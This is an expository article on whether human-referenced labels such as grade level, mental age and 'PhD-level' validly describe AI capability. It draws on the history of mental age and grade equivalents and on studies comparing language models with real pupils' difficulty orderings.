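# Grade level, mental age and PhD-level as measures of AI capability

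## What a human-referenced scale claims, and what would make it valid

A human-referenced scale is one whose levels correspond to what some group of people can do. Ages, school grades, degrees and professional ranks all supply such levels, and people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often use them. One OpenAI executive compared successive models to a toddler, a smart high-schooler and a PhD. Research papers use such labels too. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gives children's tests to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and answer in text. Its title includes the question "Is Your VLM Smarter Than a 5th Grader?" *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls the science questions in the GPQA Diamond test "PhD-level". "Expert-level" is just as common in writing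 about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points to one benchmark paper whose wording shifts from "expert-level performance" to measuring "general intelligence".

Each of these labels combines a score with a prediction. The score shows that the system got about as many answers right on certain tasks as people of the named kind do, and the prediction is about tasks it was not given. Saying that a girl reads like a ten-year-old is useful because a teacher who has never met her then knows roughly which books to give her, but the same kind of inference about a machine needs an argument to support it.

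People still infer from a model's answer to one question how it will do on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples. In each, a participant guessed how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the guess or kept it. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their guess. The revisions people did make were consistent enough that a small language model could learn to predict them.

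The three researchers illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user who realizes that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that. A user who sees the second succeed at calculus may use it for all of mathematics and get more wrong answers, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question. The researchers found a similar pattern in real models. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people predict well from one task to another when the test-taker is a person, but poorly when it is a language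 model.

### What gives a score its meaning

A norm-referenced score ranks a test-taker against a group, while a criterion-referenced score shows which defined tasks the test-taker can do, regardless of how others perform. In the ASCD article *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), the education scholar James Popham imagines a class that has spent the year on 250 hard-to-spell words. If a pupil has mastered 90 percent of them, that percentage is a criterion-referenced result. The pupil's percentile rank is norm-referenced, and could be the 98th or the 30th depending on how everyone else did. Popham adds that the difference lies in how someone interprets the score, since one spelling test can support both interpretations.

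The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the distinction in 1963. He had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War, when tests were meant to pick the best applicants for a few places, and ranks worked well for that. Later he worked on teaching methods so effective that nearly every student scored near the top, and ranks then meant very little. Ranking models on a benchmark also means very little once most models answer nearly all of it correctly.

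Sources disagree somewhat about what the criterion should be. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* describes it as a fixed standard. Popham wants a clearly described body of skills or knowledge, because a teacher can't tell from a pass mark alone what the pupil can do. "Expert-level" has the same weakness. It starts as a comparison with a group, and readers then treat it as a list of what the system can do, even though nobody has written one.

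Whether a test supports that second reading depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers assess 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. Their example of the problem is the AIME, a mathematics contest that American school pupils sit without a calculator, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score therefore does not predict how it will do on the same problems with larger numbers, where language models had trouble. The lack of larger numbers in the test would matter much less for a pupil with a calculator.

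### Difficulty ordering and the Rasch model

A difficulty ordering is the ranking of tasks from easiest to hardest for a given kind of solver. Most children can add 7 and 5 before they can add a half and a third, so for children the whole-number sum ranks as easier. Item response theory, a family of models that predict the chance of a correct answer from the solver's ability and the item's difficulty, turns such orderings into numbers. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

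P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the solver's ability and δ (delta) is the item's difficulty, with ability and difficulty on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. Tan and colleagues used this model for most of their tasks, with an allowance for lucky guesses. They used it because their 1,547 children did not all see the same items, so comparing them by the number of correct answers would have been unfair.

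Suppose a child with θ = 0 meets three items of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. For the easiest item, θ − δ is 2, so the child's chance of answering correctly is e²/(1 + e²), or about 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.50 for the middle item and 0.12 for the hardest. Now suppose the order of difficulty is reversed for a machine.

| Item difficulty for people (δ) | Child's chance | Machine's chance |
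|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0 (middling) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (hard) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Expected number correct | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The machine and the child would each get 1.5 answers correct on average. Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate from a given set of items depends only on the number correct, so a tester who scores both in the same way will, on average, give them the same ability and hence the same "age". A user who relies on that label and gives the machine ten more tasks, all easy, will expect about nine successes and get about one. If the ten tasks are hard, the user will expect about one success and get about nine, and the label will predict the machine's results correctly only on tasks of medium difficulty.

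No other choice of age would fix this. Changing θ moves the predicted chance of passing every item in the same direction, but the easy item always keeps the higher chance. The individual answers would show how the machine differs from a child. A child at θ = 0 has a 0.12 × 0.12 chance, about one in seventy, of failing the easy item and passing the hard one, while the machine does so 78% of the time. Readers can see this reversal if the tester publishes the answers item by item, but not from an age alone.

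The machine breaks what psychologists call measurement invariance, the property that a test works the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. Sühr and colleagues write this formally as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), which means that among test-takers whose true ability ξ (xi) equals y, the distribution of answers X is the same whether or not they belong to group g. If two pupils are equally good at arithmetic but one began learning English last month, they will not have the same chance of solving a word problem in English. When this happens on a single item, it is called differential item functioning, which *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines as a systematic difference in the chance of success between subgroups of equal ability. The child and the machine have equal ability according to their total scores, but the child passes the easy item 88% of the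 time and the machine 12%.

Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on language models to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may return a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They consider it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measure of a human trait unless someone has first revalidated the test for the new subjects. Some users of a label don't need to demand that much. An employer who wants invoices sorted correctly needs to know whether success on the tested invoices carries over to the rest, not whether the software has the same trait as a clerk. Without invariance, however, the human test does not justify assuming that success will carry over.

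### Three questions for any human label

**Do tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for people and machines?** Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used a Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of exam questions from the right and wrong answers of 21 language models, then compared the results with difficulties from field tests on students. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.13 for questions from the American medical licensing exam and 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, the college admission test. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models and found little or no positive correlation with most human measures of difficulty, including school grade. *RIDE* (2025) reports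 a correlation of 0.34 between the difficulty of mathematics problems for 35 models and the difficulty people had assigned them.

These correlations are low partly because the models did well. At least nine in ten models correctly answered 75.6% of the medical questions, so difficulty varied little across the questions. The mismatches were almost all questions that students found hard and models found easy. Nearly all the models solved 70.4% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, while across the four exams Li and colleagues studied, most models failed at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third. A machine that reverses the human order of difficulty is therefore an extreme case. On exams like these, the differences in difficulty that humans experience mostly shrink for models rather than reverse. Romero and colleagues argue that human and AI errors do correlate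 when researchers use a good proxy for difficulty, such as the time a task takes a person. Whether they correlate can depend on the set of tasks.

Users tend to assume that the problems people find harder are also harder for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Its success on a problem was not correlated with how hard people found it, but participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard.

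In a further experiment, people did better than the AI on one set of problems (78% against 66%) and worse on another (23% against 66%), so it made sense to give the AI only the second set. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants gave everything to the AI when it had a name and a human manner, against 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Each condition had only about 60 people, and neither used an age or a degree as a label. But such a label also encourages people to think of the system as a person, so it would be surprising if it had no similar effect.

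**Do the abilities that go together in people go together in machines?** A medical licensing exam covers a small part of what doctors do. Examiners can accept this because people who have learned enough medicine to pass have usually also learned much of what the exam leaves out. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) uses the term "fallacy of composition" for inferring an AI's broad competence from its success on a narrow task. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after they have seen evidence to the contrary.

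Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested this directly on 54 open-weight language models (models anyone can download), using text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. If the models' abilities clustered as psychologists' categories suggest, grouping the tasks by those categories should help predict performance. The categories did not do reliably better than random groupings of the same size. Models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others, but Sühr and colleagues note that this may only reflect model size and the amount of training data. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that the structure is missing because current models lack much of people's ability to monitor their own work and recover from errors. People use this ability to make up for weak spots, so intuitions about how models' performance carries over from task to task go badly wrong.

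**A machine's percentile depends on who is in the reference group.** The machine from earlier, with an estimated ability of 0, stands at about the 84th percentile of a group with an average ability of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. With the same answers, it stands at about the 16th percentile of a group with an average of 1 and the same standard deviation. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. The 67% in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment is an example, because the problems came from a test for schoolchildren but online participants answered them. That suited a study of what users expect, but the figure can't be used to assign a grade level.

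### The case for human references

Comparing machines with people is still useful despite these problems. Romero and colleagues, for all their criticism, argue that the comparison is critical for working out when AI can automate human tasks and for informing policy-makers and the public about risks, because everyone has some sense of what people can and cannot do. Some decisions depend on comparisons that a benchmark score alone doesn't provide. For example, a hospital considering handing over part of a job to an AI system needs to know how the system compares with the staff who do it now, and a regulator worried about weapons needs to know whether a novice with the system can do what used to take an expert.

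The obvious alternative to comparing models with humans is to rank them against each other. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks do this well, at least among models with the same training data, though they want new tests made for AI. But a scale built on a population of models shifts whenever better models arrive, so Romero and colleagues keep the human reference and try to calibrate it to the whole world population instead of a convenient sample.

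A human label also offers a quick guess at where a system can be trusted. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if users cannot tell where it is reliable. Users may be able to learn where it is reliable without any human comparison. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and the others bid 25 cents, a difference well within what chance could produce.

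The researchers had expected a larger gap. They suggest that people can rely on a tool very unlike a human if they understand its pattern of strengths, as they do with calculators. The pattern was easy to see in their experiment because a diagram with more boxes is visibly more complex. Most requests to a language model have no such visible sign of complexity, and the experiment doesn't show how users would cope with those.

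## Mental age and grade equivalents in human testing

Psychologists and teachers described people by age and school grade for decades before anyone described software that way. Mental age, the first such score to spread widely, grew out of a test for French schoolchildren. France had made schooling compulsory for children aged six to thirteen in 1882, and by 1904 teachers were complaining in the press about pupils who could not follow the lessons. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon published a test in 1905 to identify those pupils. In 1908 they rearranged it so that each group of tasks corresponded to an age between three and thirteen.

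### How Binet and Simon computed a mental age

Binet and Simon tried their tasks on children of different ages and assigned each task to the age at which most children passed it. Five-year-olds had to copy a square and count four coins, while nine-year-olds had to name the days of the week and give change. Some tasks matched their assigned age only loosely. For example, eleven-year-olds had to say what was silly about sentences such as "I have three brothers, Paul, Ernest and myself." Almost nobody passed this task at nine, about a quarter did at ten, and only half did at eleven.

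A child's level was the highest age at which the child passed all the tasks, or all but one. Passing at least five tasks above that level added one year, and passing ten added two.

One of their examples is Jean, who is nine. He fails two of the five tasks for nine-year-olds, one more than allowed, so his level starts at eight. He also fails two of the five tasks for ten-year-olds. But he passes three tasks at each age, and those six passes above his starting level add a year, which brings him to nine, his actual age. A child who passed every task for nine-year-olds and none for ten-year-olds would also be placed at nine.

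Binet and Simon wrote that a different rule would have given quite different results, and they warned that saying an eight-year-old is as intelligent as a seven-year-old "might cause some illusions". They spoke of a mental level, which later psychologists turned into a mental age.

### Thurstone's objection and the change to deviation IQ

Testers soon divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ. An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 125. In *The Mental Age Concept*, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1926) called the idea of mental age a failure because testers were using two definitions that give different numbers. The mental age for a score usually meant the age at which that score is the average, but it could also mean the average age of the people who get that score.

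Suppose a group of schoolchildren has an average age of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and an average test score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Age and score are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.8. The eight-year-olds are one standard deviation below the average age, so their average score is 0.8 standard deviations below 50, or 42. By the usual definition, a score of 42 is therefore a mental age of 8. But the children who score 42 are on average 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 standard deviations below the average age, or about 8.7 years old. Their average age is above 8 because the group has more nine- and ten-year-olds who are a little behind than six- and seven-year-olds who are ahead. The two definitions would agree at every score only if age and score correlated perfectly.

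Even if testers had agreed on one definition of mental age, it would not have worked for adults, because average scores on these tests stopped rising somewhere in the teens. If sixteen-year-olds and forty-year-olds have the same average score, then by the usual definition that score is a mental age of both 16 and 40. Thurstone points out that by the other definition it might be 35 or more, depending on how many people of each age the tester happened to recruit.

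Testers usually took the average score of sixteen- or eighteen-year-olds as the adult level. Some people then concluded from tests of American soldiers that the average adult had a mental age of 12 or 13. The journalist Walter Lippmann ridiculed this, pointing out that the army results were at least as good a guide to what adults score as a few hundred tests on schoolchildren. Dividing mental age by actual age to calculate IQ made the problem worse. An average forty-year-old with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 16/40 × 100 = 40, unless the tester capped the age used in the calculation.

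Thurstone proposed comparing people with others of their own age, by percentile or by the number of standard deviations from the average. This still allowed comparisons across ages, since a tester could report that an eight-year-old stood at the 70th percentile for eight-year-olds and the 50th for ten-year-olds. Modern IQ tests, including the children's tests that researchers have since given to machines, do much the same:

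IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for the age group) / standard deviation for the age group

Thurstone's eight-year-old, at the 70th percentile, is about 0.52 standard deviations above average and so has an IQ of about 108. Psychologists call this kind of score a deviation IQ, and David Wechsler's 1955 adult test used it. It is still called a quotient, although psychologists no longer calculate it by dividing mental age by actual age.

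The change solved the problem with adults but removed the link between a score and specific tasks. A mental age corresponded to a list of tasks, such as giving change or naming the days of the week. A deviation IQ is purely norm-referenced, so a score of 108 at age eight reflects a very different set of skills from 108 at age forty.

### What a grade equivalent of 7.2 means

Schools kept the idea of mental age in the form of age and grade equivalents. The American special-education site Wrightslaw gives an example in which children aged ten years and six months have a median score of 17, so a score of 17 has an age equivalent of 10-6. This matches the usual definition of mental age. A grade equivalent uses school grades and months instead, so 7.2 means two months into seventh grade.

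A publisher can report a grade equivalent of 7.2 without testing any seventh-graders. It could, for example, give a 60-question test of fourth-grade mathematics to pupils at the start of third, fourth and fifth grade, then extend the line through their average scores into seventh grade.

| Start of grade | Average score | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | Pupils took the test |
| 4 | 20 | Pupils took the test |
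| 5 | 30 | Pupils took the test |
| 6 | 40 | Extended line |
| 7 | 50 | Extended line |

A fourth-grader who gets 52 questions right on a fourth-grade mathematics test receives a grade equivalent of 7.2. *Understanding Grade Equivalents and Other Standardized Test Scores*, a guide for parents, explains that the score compares a child with pupils in other grades on the same grade-level material. The 7.2 is an estimate of the point in school at which an average pupil would score 52 on the same test. It does not show that the girl is ready for seventh-grade mathematics, as her parents may conclude, because the test had none in it. The average pupil at that point would have studied two more years of mathematics that she may never have seen.

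The estimate is unreliable because it depends on how quickly the publisher assumes pupils improve. If the publisher assumes that pupils gain only five points a year after the start of fifth grade, the girl's score of 52 becomes a grade equivalent of 9.4. The British test provider CEM acknowledges in *What are the minimum and maximum age equivalent scores* that a pupil's reading age can be far above the age of the oldest child it assessed. It suggests treating a reading age of sixteen simply as a very good score for the child's age.

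Age and grade equivalents can mislead even without extrapolation. Neighboring age groups often differ by only a few points on average, and Brookes Publishing's *TILLS Frequently Asked Question* reports clinical tests on which one or two more correct answers raised a child's equivalent by half a year or more. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* warns that users cannot add, subtract or average these scores, because a year's difference represents different amounts of skill at different points on the scale. For example, children learn the mechanics of writing quickly in the first grades and more slowly later.

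An equivalent also doesn't show how much pupils in the same grade differ. Riverside Insights explains in *WJ IV™- Age and Grade Equivalents vs. Standard Scores and Percentile Ranks* that the calculation uses only each group's average, so a pupil can have the same grade equivalent on two tests but different percentiles. A pupil starting fifth grade who scores 20 on the test above has a grade equivalent of 4.0, a year behind. About 16% of fifth-graders score lower than that if their scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only about 2% do if it is 5, in which case a teacher should be much more worried.

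In 1981 the International Reading Association passed a resolution urging anyone who gives standardized reading tests to "abandon the practice of using grade equivalents" for both individual pupils and groups. MetaMetrics quotes the resolution in *The Hippocratic Oath and Grade Equivalents*, and cites the 1985 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* among the works that document misconceptions about these scores. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education publish the *Standards* jointly. MetaMetrics has a commercial interest because it sells a competing reading scale, but publishers that report grade equivalents give similar warnings.

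### Adults with a "mental age of six"

These scores are most damaging when used for people whose development has not followed the usual course. *The Down Syndrome Profile Emerges Gradually Across Early Development* (2026) warns that a child with Down syndrome who understands language at an age equivalent of 24 months may fail some tasks that most two-year-olds pass and pass others that most fail.

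The gap is wider with adults. Binet and Simon wrote that a forty-year-old with the general mental level of a five-year-old could often name the days, months, coins and playing cards, most of which ordinary children learned at eight or later. Because such an adult had had 35 more years than a five-year-old to learn them, Binet and Simon left these tasks out when testing adults.

Disability advocates object that a mental age hides the years a person has lived. Joanna Grace (2025), in *Is a Learning Disabled Person "Just Like an X Year Old?"*, writes that she stopped playing chess with her son after he beat her when he was six. She could call herself a six-year-old at chess, and nobody would take that as a description of the rest of her. People are less careful about her 23-year-old friend, whom they describe as being at the level of a five-year-old. He reads and writes roughly like a child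 in the first years of school, but he has an adult's sexuality and 23 years of experience to talk about. A parent makes the same point in Christianity Today's *Mental Age*, about a man whose sister gave his mental age as eight. He took the bus to work every day and did his job, which no eight-year-old does.

The wrong inference can affect people's legal rights. The Small Places' blog post *Against mental age* (2014) criticizes the repeated use of mental ages in judgments from the English court that decides for adults who may lack the capacity to decide for themselves. In one case the judge said that a court could not conclude that an adult with a mental age of seven lacks capacity simply because a seven-year-old does, but he still called the figure "an important guide". In 2000 the British Psychological Society had advised psychologists to avoid mental ages when reporting on adults, although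 it accepted that children's tests might have some use for assessing particular tasks.

Some people who work with disabled adults defend a limited use of the comparison. Rogers and McGuire (2024), in *Mental age and intellectual disability*, surveyed 43 psychologists in Ireland, and 20 said the term "mental age" was still in clinical use. Respondents saw problems with the term but struggled to find another as brief and easy to understand. Sheridan Forster (2023), in *He is just like a two-year-old*, argues that for people with severe or profound intellectual disability, an age comparison can help carers notice small skills, choose the next one to work on and give the right support. In her view, it does not justify dressing adults like children, talking down to them or restricting what they may do. She suggests telling support workers that certain of a person's skills are like those of a typical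 child of a given age in months, and then explaining what support the person needs as a result.

Age equivalents can also show progress that a deviation score misses. A girl might understand language like an average child of 18 months when she is four, and like an average child of 24 months when she is six. Her understanding has improved, but her deviation score may have fallen because other children improved more, or it may have been at the test's minimum both times. *Cognitive and behavioral clinical outcome assessments in children* (2026), a review on severe childhood epilepsies, suggests for this reason that age equivalents or raw scores may track a patient's progress better.

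Mental age can also be used to compare adults with one another rather than with children. Doctors looking for early dementia in a person with Down syndrome have to tell a new decline from a lifelong disability. *Acquired mild cognitive impairment in adults with Down syndrome* (2022) reports typical memory and thinking scores for 114 adults aged 26 to 39, grouped by mental age equivalent based on vocabulary or daily living skills. A patient who scores well below others in the same group may be declining. Mental age is used only to sort the adults into groups, so any other measure of ability that stays fairly stable in early dementia could replace it.

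Grace and Forster disagree less than they first seem to. Grace accepts an age as a brief description for listeners who know its limits, and she advises anyone who hears that a man is like a five-year-old to ask, "In what regard?" Forster suggests wording that already specifies this.

### Why the scale worked for most children

The 1908 scale worked fairly well for typical schoolchildren. Of the 203 pupils whose results Binet and Simon tabulated, 103 tested at exactly their own age, 86 were off by one year, and only 14 were off by two.

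This was true even though children did not all pass the tasks in the same order. When ten nine-year-olds took five tasks for their own age and five for age ten, they passed 44 of 50 attempts at the first set and 36 of 50 at the second, and they differed in which of the harder tasks they passed. Binet and Simon never found a task where passing it guaranteed success on all the easier ones, and they considered it absurd to judge a child by any single task. But across many tasks the individual differences largely averaged out, because development follows a broadly shared order. Children of the same age had usually had about the same amount of time to learn to talk, and their schools taught them the same things at about the same time. Hardly any child could count backward from 20 much before the usual age.

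Binet and Simon met a few children whom the scale could not place sensibly. One was a six-year-old girl who had reportedly had epileptic attacks and whose memory was too weak to repeat a sentence or a string of numbers correctly. She failed two of the tasks for four-year-olds, so the rule placed her at the three-year level, even though she could do some of the tasks for older children.

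## School grade as a scale for language models

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, described the company's progress at Dartmouth's engineering school. Digital Trends quotes her describing GPT-3 as "maybe toddler-level intelligence" and GPT-4 as more like a smart high-schooler. She expected "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When asked for a date, she suggested a year and a half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

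Murati forecast PhD-level intelligence only "for specific tasks", so people can check the forecast once somebody lists the tasks. She did not list them in the quoted remarks, and she mentioned no test behind the toddler or high-schooler comparisons. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), Dartmouth's report of the talk, kept the qualifier. A post on X that Digital Trends reproduced left it out and said the next generation would be "PhD-level". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the PhD comparison for GPT-5 the following year.

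The same month, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that put GPT-2 at about preschool level, GPT-3 at elementary school level and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-schooler. He based these levels on impressions of what each model could do. According to the essay, GPT-2 could barely count to five, and its article summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random. GPT-3 could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy, while GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated code.

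Aschenbrenner had firmer evidence about computing power. He estimated that the computing power used for leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms contributed a similar gain, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He also expected gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out longer tasks. From these trends he predicted another jump as large as the one from preschool to high school by 2027. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* quotes his conclusion that it would probably "take us to models that can outperform PhDs". He could have predicted a large jump from the same trends without mentioning school.

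GPT-3 is a toddler on one scale and an elementary schooler on the other, and nobody had a test that could settle which was right. The individual stages also mix skills from different ages. GPT-2 was worse than many preschoolers at counting to five, but it could summarize an article badly, which no preschooler can do.

GPT-4's performance was uneven too. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) cites its results on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-schoolers take to earn college credit. GPT-4 scored high enough for credit in every subject except English language and English literature, where it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. People who knew GPT-4 mainly for its fluent English would hardly have expected it to fall short in those two subjects.

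### How models compare with real pupils

A more direct way to check a school label is to give models questions that pupils have already answered. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. About half the questions were in mathematics and half in reading, and none had pictures. NAEP publishes the share of pupils who chose each answer. The models ranged from small ones such as Mistral 7B to OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 model that works through a problem before answering.

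They used the Rasch model to put pupils and models on one scale. Each question's difficulty δ came from the share p of pupils who got it right:

δ = ln((1 − p) / p)

A question that half the pupils get right has a difficulty of 0, and one that only 20% get right has a difficulty of about 1.4. The researchers estimated each model's ability θ from its answers and converted it into a percentile. For example, a model with θ = 2.3 has a 91% chance of correctly answering a question that half the pupils get right, and is at the 99th percentile of pupils. The conversion assumes that pupils' abilities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their real spread may differ, so the percentiles are approximate.

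| Model | Math, grade 4 | Math, grade 8 | Math, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 43.5 | 63.7 | 94.3 | 84.8 | 83.9 |

Strong models such as o3-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored far above the average pupil, who is at the 50th percentile, in every grade, so no grade fitted them. "Smart twelfth-grader" may not fit o3-mini either, because it got 9% of the fourth-grade mathematics questions wrong, and it isn't clear that a smart twelfth-grader would.

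Mistral 7B scored fairly close to the student average in mathematics in all three grades, which would be very strange in a child. An average twelfth-grader has had eight more years of mathematics than a fourth-grader and should find most fourth-grade questions easy, but Mistral got a third of the fourth-grade questions wrong. A tester who used only the fourth-grade questions, or only the twelfth-grade ones, would have rated it slightly above average for that grade.

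The study could not assign proper grade equivalents, because NAEP reports how pupils did only on questions for their own grade.

Even so, all 11 models got a smaller share of the twelfth-grade questions right than of the fourth-grade questions, in both subjects. For o3-mini, the share fell from 91% to 78% in mathematics and from 95% to 85% in reading. This is compatible with Kordi and colleagues' finding of little or no correlation between school grade and the difficulty of individual questions for models. Each NAEP set had between 61 and 106 questions, and an average over that many can fall from one grade to the next even if grade is a poor predictor of any single question's difficulty.

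School stages, like grade equivalents, are also a poor unit for measuring progress because they are unevenly spaced. On NAEP's reading scale, the average score rises from 217 in grade 4 to 262 in grade 8, but only to 285 in grade 12. Aschenbrenner forecasts another "preschooler-to-high-schooler-sized" jump, but it is unclear how big that jump is even for children.

### Telling a model to act like a fourth-grader

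Developers of teaching software want to try lessons and test questions on simulated pupils before using them in a classroom. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore also told each model to answer as an average student in the relevant grade. In their most detailed prompt, they asked the model to consider first whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the wrong answer the student would most likely choose.

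The effect of telling models to act like a pupil varied widely. In fourth-grade reading, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from the 98th percentile to the 5th. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from the 89th percentile to the 45th in fourth-grade mathematics, close to the target, but from the 71st to the 12th in eighth-grade mathematics. The instructions hardly affected o3-mini, which stayed above the 86th percentile in every grade and subject. SocraticLM, which had extra training on teaching material, improved slightly at reading.

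Mistral 7B came closest to what the researchers wanted, scoring between the 49th and 69th percentiles on all six sets of questions, but it needed a different prompt for each subject. No single combination of model and prompt worked on all six sets. A developer who wants to find out whether a new test question is confusing also needs more than an average score. The simulated pupil has to get wrong the questions that real pupils get wrong, and a percentile does not show whether it does.

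Li and colleagues had even less success when they told models to answer as a student with a weak grasp of the subject, without asking for likely wrong answers. GPT-5 got 94% of the medical licensing questions right, compared with 95% without the instruction. For most models the change was under one percentage point, and models sometimes scored higher with the instruction. Asking for plausible wrong answers, as Srivatsa and colleagues did, changes the score more, but often by far too much.

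### Predicting what pupils find hard

Experienced teachers can often tell which questions students will struggle with, even when they would answer correctly themselves. Li and colleagues tested whether models can do the same by showing 21 models each question with its correct answer and asking how difficult students would find it. For the medical licensing questions, there was very good evidence of the actual difficulty, since more than 300 medical students had tried each one.

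Across the four exams, the rank correlation between the models' difficulty estimates and the students' results averaged 0.28. Very small, old models did worst, with Llama 2 7B at 0.04. Beyond a certain point, though, more capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Advanced models agreed more with each other than with the students, and they tended to rate most questions as easy. Averaging several models' estimates helps only a little, because they share many of the same mistakes.

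The models were also bad at predicting their own errors. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. Guessing would give 50%, and the models averaged 56%. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67%.

Newer models also tend to underestimate difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each already classified as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labeled 57% of the hard questions easy and only 5% hard. The older GPT-4.1 labeled 43% of them hard.

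GPT-5.4's labels still partly followed the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.40, because the few questions it did not label easy were mostly hard. Much of its error came from placing nearly every question too low. Telling a model to take the view of a weak student sometimes corrected this. GPT-5 improved from 0.14 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, but several other models got worse.

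### Evidence that the orders partly agree

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models make more mistakes on the questions students find harder, which is separate from whether they can judge that difficulty. It used questions from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. It sorted fill-in-the-blank vocabulary questions by the number of blanks, from one to three, and mathematics questions by their official labels, medium or hard. The five student testers did clearly worse as the questions became harder, but the models showed no clear decline.

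Very high scores helped to hide any pattern on the exams that Li and colleagues studied, but they don't explain the GRE vocabulary result, because the models got only 61% to 80% of those questions right with step-by-step prompts. The GRE study is still weak evidence on its own, because it had only five testers and covered a narrow range of difficulty, with two or three levels. Some of the accuracy figures are also surprising. GPT-5 got at most 48% of the GRE's numeric-entry questions right, although Li and colleagues found that it got 92% of SAT mathematics questions right. Some of the errors may have come from how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers.

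Hardy found a similar lack of pattern when language models marked pupils' short written answers. He combined 890 results from studies that had used the same ten questions. A question's difficulty for human markers, judged by how well they agreed with each other, had no detectable effect on how well the models marked the answers. Some of the questions that were easiest for people to mark were among the hardest for models.

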